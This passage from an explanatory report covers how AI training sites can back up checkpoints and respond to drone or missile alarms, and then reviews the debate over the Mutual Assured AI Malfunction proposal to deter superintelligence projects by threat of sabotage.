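A model in training commonly uses 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down into 2 for the working parameters, 2 for the latest corrections to them, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameters and 8 for the optimizer's averages. A trillion parameters therefore need 16 terabytes. A checkpoint can be slightly smaller because it can omit the corrections. MLCommons uses 15 terabytes for a model this size.

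transfer time = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Sixteen terabytes are 128 trillion bits, which take 320 seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. The table also shows two smaller copies and assumes the link runs at full speed.

| Link | Full state, 16 TB | Compressed state, 7 TB | Working parameters only, 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 21 min 20 s | 9 min 20 s | 2 min 40 s |
| 400 gigabits per second | 5 min 20 s | 2 min 20 s | 40 s |

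The middle column uses a result from *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reduced the memory for training from 16 to 7 bytes per parameter without a loss of quality. The last column is for a usable model without the optimizer's averages.

*LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) describes a method that saves each layer of the model separately, and reports checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller. In that best case, a 16-terabyte checkpoint would shrink to 0.7 terabytes and take less than a minute to send, even over the slower link. The method is for the later stages of training, and a restored model combines layers saved at different times.

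In the earlier example, a small drone launched nearby gives 100 seconds of warning. The faster link can send 5 terabytes in that time, less than a third of the full state. The long-range drone gives 600 seconds, which is enough to send the full state over the faster link but not over the slower one. The attack may also cut the cable or the power before the transfer ends. A partial copy may be useless, so the receiving site should keep the previous complete copy until it has checked the new one.

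Companies that train on cheap rented GPUs already face a milder version of this problem, because the cloud provider can take the GPUs back at short notice, sometimes before the latest checkpoint has reached local storage (*Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs*, 2025).

Sending copies off site all the time is safer than waiting for an alarm, because it requires no warning. A 100-gigabit link in constant use delivers a full copy every 21 minutes, so when an attack comes, the newest complete copy off site is between 21 and 43 minutes old.

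Young's formula suggests that even this is more than a company needs while attacks are rare. Suppose an attack destroys the site once every five years on average, and preparing an off-site copy delays training by 5 seconds. The best interval between copies is about 11 hours. If attacks came every 60 days on average, it would be 2 hours. The formula assumes that attacks come at random, so an owner who receives strategic warning should shorten the interval at once.

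Having an old copy rather than none saves far more than having a newer copy rather than an old one. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, restarting a run on 100,000 chips from a copy that is 11 hours old costs $3.3 million in lost work. If there is no copy and the site is lost 60 days into the run, the lost work costs $432 million.

### Protection against theft

A fast backup link would also let an attacker steal the model quickly. The draft SL5 standard therefore caps the data that can leave the machines holding the weights. If a company set the cap so that stealing 2 terabytes of parameters would take a year, the link could carry only about half a megabit per second, and a single 16-terabyte backup would take eight years.

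Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted physical media. Sixteen terabytes fit on a few drives. If copying takes 30 minutes and the trip to another site takes 2 hours, one delivery a day means that the newest copy there is between 2.5 and 26.5 hours old. The average of 14.5 hours is less than 1 percent of a 90-day run. Two deliveries a day would reduce the average to 8.5 hours, and the company could add more when the threat rises. Somebody could rob the courier, so the encryption keys must travel separately or not at all.

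An encrypted link can keep the remote copy much more up to date. The sending site would encrypt the data before they leave the building, and the receiving site would store them without the key. This protects against someone who taps the cable or breaks into the store, but an insider could still try to send the weights elsewhere. To prevent this, the encryption device would have to accept only one destination and one key, and nobody on site should be able to change either. The link would still need an exception under the draft, which bars groups of machines holding the weights at different sites from connecting directly over a network. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be secure enough against a hostile state.

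A vault on the same campus avoids most of this conflict. Ten full copies take 160 terabytes, which fit in a single rack that gives off very little heat. Burying that rack is far easier than burying a data hall, and a fast local connection could update it every few minutes. The vault would protect the copies from a drone or a fire in the hall, but the company couldn't reach them if it lost access to the whole campus. A vault plus a daily delivery off site seems the best compromise for a company that wants to follow the draft.

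The keys to the backups have to survive as well. The draft requires AI chips to store certain keys in hardware that the rest of the server cannot read. If those chips held the only key to the backups, an attack that destroyed the chips would make every backup unreadable. The company could divide the key among five people in different cities so that any three could restore it. Adding more holders would make recovery more likely but theft easier.

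A checkpoint is also useless without the software that reads it and the training data the run has yet to use. Both change slowly, so the company can copy them in advance. A trial restart at the other site is the only good proof that nothing is missing.

### The order of actions after an alarm

Staff go to shelter first, because they can get there in a minute or two and a false alarm does little harm. For the machines, operators have to weigh what each action would save in an attack against the harm it would do if no attack follows. The times below are illustrative and depend on the site.

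| Time left | Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | Send staff to shelter, start no new writes | A few minutes of work |
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | Save the run to the vault, then stop writes | Seconds of training |
| 2 to 10 minutes | Power down the chips in steps, then the cooling | Half an hour or more to restart |
| Over 10 minutes | Move users to other sites, finish the off-site copy | Slower or reduced service |

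Operators stop writes because an interrupted write can leave a damaged file. If a save takes 18 seconds and only 10 remain, starting it gains nothing, and operators should protect the previous checkpoint instead.

With more time, an extra save is almost always worthwhile. If the run saves every 19 minutes, a sudden power cut destroys 9.5 minutes of work on average, so an extra save that pauses the chips for 5 seconds is worthwhile if the chance of a power cut is higher than about 1 percent. Software could start the extra save automatically on any credible alarm.

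Shutting down needs better evidence, such as a confirmed drone heading for the site, because restarting takes so long. Stopping tens of thousands of GPUs at once can also change the site's demand by tens of megawatts, which strains the grid, as Meta found with Llama 3. Stopping them in groups makes each change smaller. Shutting down a 100-megawatt hall in ten steps, 10 seconds apart, takes 90 seconds. Since one stopped group halts the whole training job, the other groups may have to run dummy calculations to keep drawing power until they are shut down.

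Cooling should continue until the chips have cooled. The operators can then stop the fans and close the air intakes to keep out soot. The storage and network systems should stay on until the copy has finished transferring, since they use only a small part of the power.

Operators can start sending new user requests to other sites at the first credible alarm, because this is easy to reverse. Moving all the users takes longest. The other sites need the model already loaded and enough free chips to run it. If they lack spare capacity, they must first stop less important work. If the threatened halls serve users, rerouting should begin before the power-down, even if it cannot finish in time.

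### A saved model without a cluster

An off-site copy saves the work already done, but the company still needs chips to continue it. Suppose a run needs 90 days on 100,000 chips and an attack destroys the site on day 60. If the company can find 20,000 similar chips elsewhere, and speed is proportional to the number of chips, the remaining 30 days of work will take 150 days. Without the copy, the company would have to start again, and the run would take 450 days. The copy saves 300 days, but the run still finishes four months later than planned.

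Memory is not the main obstacle to moving the run. The GPUs in Lablup's cluster have 192 gigabytes each, so 84 of them could hold the 16 terabytes, although training needs additional memory. The saved state has to be divided differently for the new number of chips, and Han and colleagues built their software to do this.

Companies do not keep a spare cluster idle, so the replacement chips usually have to come from experiments and services at other sites. Management can choose in advance which of these to interrupt. A company that already trains one model across distant sites has copies of the model and some of the replacement chips in place.

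If no large cluster is available, the company might finish the run early. Meta ended its Llama 3 training with a short final stage that gradually reduced the size of the adjustments to the model's weights to zero. A smaller cluster could run a similar stage on the rescued checkpoint. The resulting model would probably be weaker than planned, but the company could use it while it rebuilds.

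## The proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between the great powers. The largest AI projects would stay open to sabotage by rival states, so that no government could expect to dominate the others through AI. A project's owner would take nearly the opposite view and count it as an improvement that a training run with a copy in another city is harder to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

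### How the threat is meant to work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. The only state with superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrent. The state might also lose control of the system, endangering everyone. Rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would disrupt the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

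The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack would have brought a devastating response. The resemblance is loose, because under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds instead of retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

The threatened acts form an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, and ends with threats against things unrelated to AI. The three authors think strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary because spying and cyber sabotage are relatively easy. If they are right, the owner of an AI compute facility should expect a hostile state to infiltrate the facility's network or staff long before any missile strike.

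Under the proposal, governments would tell one another which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. The proposal also calls for building data centers in remote places. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that an attack there would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Governments would later supplement spying with inspections and other forms of verification.

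The people who proposed MAIM have not always presented it as even-handed. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes it as a way to maintain strategic advantage and restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official who read that might doubt that the restraint would be mutual.

### Why the authors think hardening fails

There are four arguments against hardening a data center. Burying a very large one is expensive, and the heat it produces makes burial harder. Burial also delays the project by years. A bunker is difficult to expand or refit when better chips come out. An attacker who cannot break through the roof can still use an insider or a hacker, sabotage the site during construction, cut off the supply of chips, or threaten something else the owner's country values.

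Cost looks like the weakest of the four, since estimates for the UAE's campus suggest that burial would add less than a fifth to the price of a $30 billion cluster. Delay is more serious because, at the current rate of growth, the largest site elsewhere would become more than three times as powerful during a year that a company lost to digging.

The strongest part of the proposal's argument is that the attacker can choose among routes. This applies the path analysis used in nuclear security to a whole AI project, but it proves only that a thick roof is not enough. An owner who also vets the staff and protects the network can leave the attacker with only slow and uncertain routes, which weakens deterrence because the sabotage may well fail.

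In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to find ways around its vulnerability to sabotage. It could move training to another site after an attack, spread it over several sites from the start, or put a military project underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures would take a lot of time and effort and make the state less competitive.

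### Whether a rival would notice in time

A state can only disrupt a dangerous project that it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government may miss a rival's breakthrough, or may see one stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and wrongly conclude that a race has begun.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose analysts watch 50 large projects, one of which is dangerous, and they have a 90 percent chance of recognizing the dangerous one and a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so if a government attacked after every alarm, about 73 percent of its targets would be harmless data centers.

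Satellite images can show how many buildings and cooling units a data center has, but not whether its developers have found a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. An article in AI Frontiers concludes that watching chips, computing power and data centers is not enough. Hendrycks edits the magazine, which also published his reply.

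The red line that would trigger sabotage is also in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, argues that this leaves almost no margin for error, because a state would have to react at the last possible moment. AI companies also automate their research gradually, so a rival may never have a clear violation to point to.

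Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a red line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to prompt a nuclear response, yet no one seems willing to test the threshold. Where talks fail, they expect early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

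That last answer has a practical weakness, because a covert act sends a message only if the other side recognizes that it was deliberate. Large training runs break down every few hours, so engineers could easily mistake a deliberate fault for another broken chip.

MIRI also points out that MAIM is circular, because states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests setting the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous progress by agreement while keeping today's safe applications available.

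### Whether sabotage could stop a project without a war

MIRI doubts that a government could stop the project even if it noticed in time. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint after someone tampers with a training run, and they can switch off the power when they notice malicious software spreading. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

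In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr makes a similar point about strikes, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Proponents of MAIM reply that only a few sites matter at the frontier. How many sites an attacker would have to hit depends largely on how much other AI work the victim is willing to give up. If the leading project uses a quarter of a country's AI chips, a government that stopped all other AI work could in principle keep the project at full speed until the country had lost more than three-quarters of its chips. In practice, moving the work would also take time, and not every site could run it.

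Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it can make the riskiest methods less attractive and force a rival to spend money on protection instead of research. This claim is more modest than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests, since a rival that accepts the delays can still reach superintelligence.

The objection that sabotage could escalate is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that if China struck with long-range missiles, it seems the United States would not know that the strike was non-nuclear. In an earlier RAND critique, Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

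Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is fair for poor intelligence, because governments will misjudge each other under any policy. It is less convincing for attacks prepared in advance, because MAIM encourages such preparation, which shortens the time between a false alarm and a strike. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats and low under a coordinated halt, although they favor the halt themselves.

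Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to become nearly powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

Multiplying the three factors gives about a 25 percent chance that events follow the proposal. The first two matter more to a data center owner, because the sabotage does its damage whether or not Washington backs down. Their product is 42 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and raising all three by ten points would change the 25 percent to 39 percent, while lowering them by ten points would change it to 15 percent.

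### Hardening and the temptation to strike first

The central disagreement for those defending data centers is whether protection against a state's attack makes such an attack less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardens its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, they write, others will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". A supporter of MAIM who replied below Wildeford and Delaney's article went further, suggesting that a state could threaten a large underground data center while it is being built.

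Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He thinks peace held because neither side could win by striking first. He wants the United States to hide, disperse, actively defend and harden its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Their plan is meant to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, not to win the race.

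Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. They call it risky but note that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". Supporters of MAIM fear that bunkers are built for this purpose, and a rival cannot tell from satellite images which strategy a bunker serves. Mazarr's list has a related problem, since a government that hides data centers will find it hard to reassure anyone about what is in them.

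The Cold War comparison also leaves out that a protected data center might become more powerful over time, if Hendrycks and his coauthors are right that superintelligence could bring sudden dominance. A protected missile submarine only lets its owner retaliate. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment at which one side wins. If he is right, a protected data center is more like a power plant, and a rival has little reason to attack it.

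*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. A much simpler calculation shows how hardening can either deter a strike or provoke an earlier one. Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 points to a rival, and that the rival loses 40 points to retaliation whether or not its strike succeeds. A strike succeeds 60 percent of the time against an unprotected site and 30 percent against a hardened one. Hardening takes a year, by which time the rival will know whether the project is dangerous. The table gives the rival's expected gain compared with never striking.

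| Rival's estimate that the project is dangerous | Strike now | Wait, site stays unprotected | Wait, site is hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −25 | +5 | 0 |
| 70% | +2 | +14 | 0 |

If the site stays unprotected, the rival does better to wait, whether it thinks the project is probably harmless or is 70 percent sure it is dangerous, and to strike only if the danger turns out to be real. If builders are already hardening the site, a rival that thinks the project is probably harmless never strikes, because after a year a strike would lose more than it gains. A rival that is 70 percent sure of the danger strikes at once, because it would lose the chance by waiting. The threshold for striking at once is a two-thirds probability of danger, where 60 points times the probability equals the 40-point loss from a strike.

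Hardening a data center also changes its owner's calculation. If a project costs 50 points, success is worth 100, and the owner expects an attack, the unprotected project has an expected return of 40 and is not worth starting. Hardening raises the expected return to 70, which makes the project worthwhile. The same site can therefore see both the effect Mazarr is counting on, that the rival loses interest in striking, and the one Hendrycks and Khoja worry about, that the owner becomes interested in racing.

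The numbers are invented, and no government knows the real ones, but the calculation suggests that the danger is greatest while hardening work is visibly under way at a site rivals already suspect. Building in protection from the start, before any advanced chips arrive, gives rivals less reason to strike early. The calculation also favors combining hardening with inspections. If inspectors can lower a rival's estimate from 70 to 25 percent, hardening prevents a strike instead of provoking one. Both camps already support more transparency, so this may be the easiest measure for them to agree on.

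### Protection against terrorists and criminals

None of the works discussed here objects to protecting AI sites against terrorists, thieves or lone saboteurs. Keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands is a separate part of the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, and Wildeford and Delaney support it. Barnett and Scher go further and make such protection a condition of mutual sabotage, which largely requires security strong enough to keep AI systems from non-state groups but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it.

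The disagreement is over the upper levels of RAND's security scale, since nobody in this debate argues against SL3, which is aimed at criminals and insiders. For readers who prefer MAIM, Delaney's list of policies includes not pursuing SL5, the level for the most capable states, because rivals who can observe a project and disrupt it with cyberattacks have less reason to use missiles. For readers who would rather have the United States race ahead, he instead lists hardening data centers early and investing in training across several sites. The SL5 Task Force is therefore working toward a level of protection that a supporter of MAIM may consider destabilizing.

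An owner can't leave a gap in a site's defenses for a foreign intelligence service without also leaving it for any criminal gang that finds it. States can also hire local criminals, and an owner may not learn for years who carried out an attack, as happened at Metcalf.

It makes more sense to classify the protective measures than the attackers. Guards, vetting, drone detection, concrete around transformers, spare parts and off-site backups help against criminals, terrorists, fires and accidents. An owner can justify all of them without taking a view on great-power relations, even though some would also weaken an attack by a state. Secret sites, data halls buried deep enough to survive missiles, and security against the best foreign spies are needed almost only against states. Decisions about those measures belong with governments, which can at least explain them to their rivals.

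The UAE's idea of putting sensitive data centers inside mountains falls into this second group. The planners have in mind an attack by Iran, which is not competing to build superintelligence, but a state that is competing would also see the tunnels.

### What the 2026 strikes can show

The attacks in the Gulf and Russia support the proposal on two points. They showed that states will strike data centers and that national air defenses will not always stop them. In 2025, the critics could still treat a missile attack on a data center as almost unthinkable. Wildeford and Delaney described it as "beyond the pale", and Delaney called strikes on civilian AI projects far outside the accepted norms between states.

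They provide much less evidence about its main claim, because Iran and Ukraine were already at war. Delaney had anticipated this difference and wrote that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. A government at war has faced most of the political consequences of using force before it chooses its next target, whereas MAIM would require a government at peace to risk a war because of what a rival's computers might do later.

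Iran and Ukraine also had different motives from those in the proposal. Both were retaliating, and neither claimed to be preventing superintelligence. Neither country was a leading competitor in AI, and Yandex's supercomputers were too old and small for their loss to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead.

Construction of Stargate UAE continued after Iran threatened it, but this doesn't show that a threat aimed at AI development would fail. Iran made its threat conditional on American attacks on Iranian power plants, so the UAE could not have removed the danger by building a smaller cluster.

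The aftermath partly supports the critics. Yandex's account of moving its supercomputers to new sites fits MIRI's expectation that sabotage would delay a project but not end it. Wildeford and Delaney had warned that projects might go underground, and planners in the UAE and Russia have since taken up the idea. Wartime bombing may, however, give governments a stronger reason to do this than a peacetime threat would.

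Deterrence is also hard to observe when it works. If a government quietly slowed an AI project because it feared sabotage, outsiders would see only a delay, which could have many causes. Better evidence would be an admission by a state at peace that it had disrupted a rival's project because of its AI capabilities, or internal records showing that a government held back because it expected such an attack, but the strikes of 2026 provided neither.
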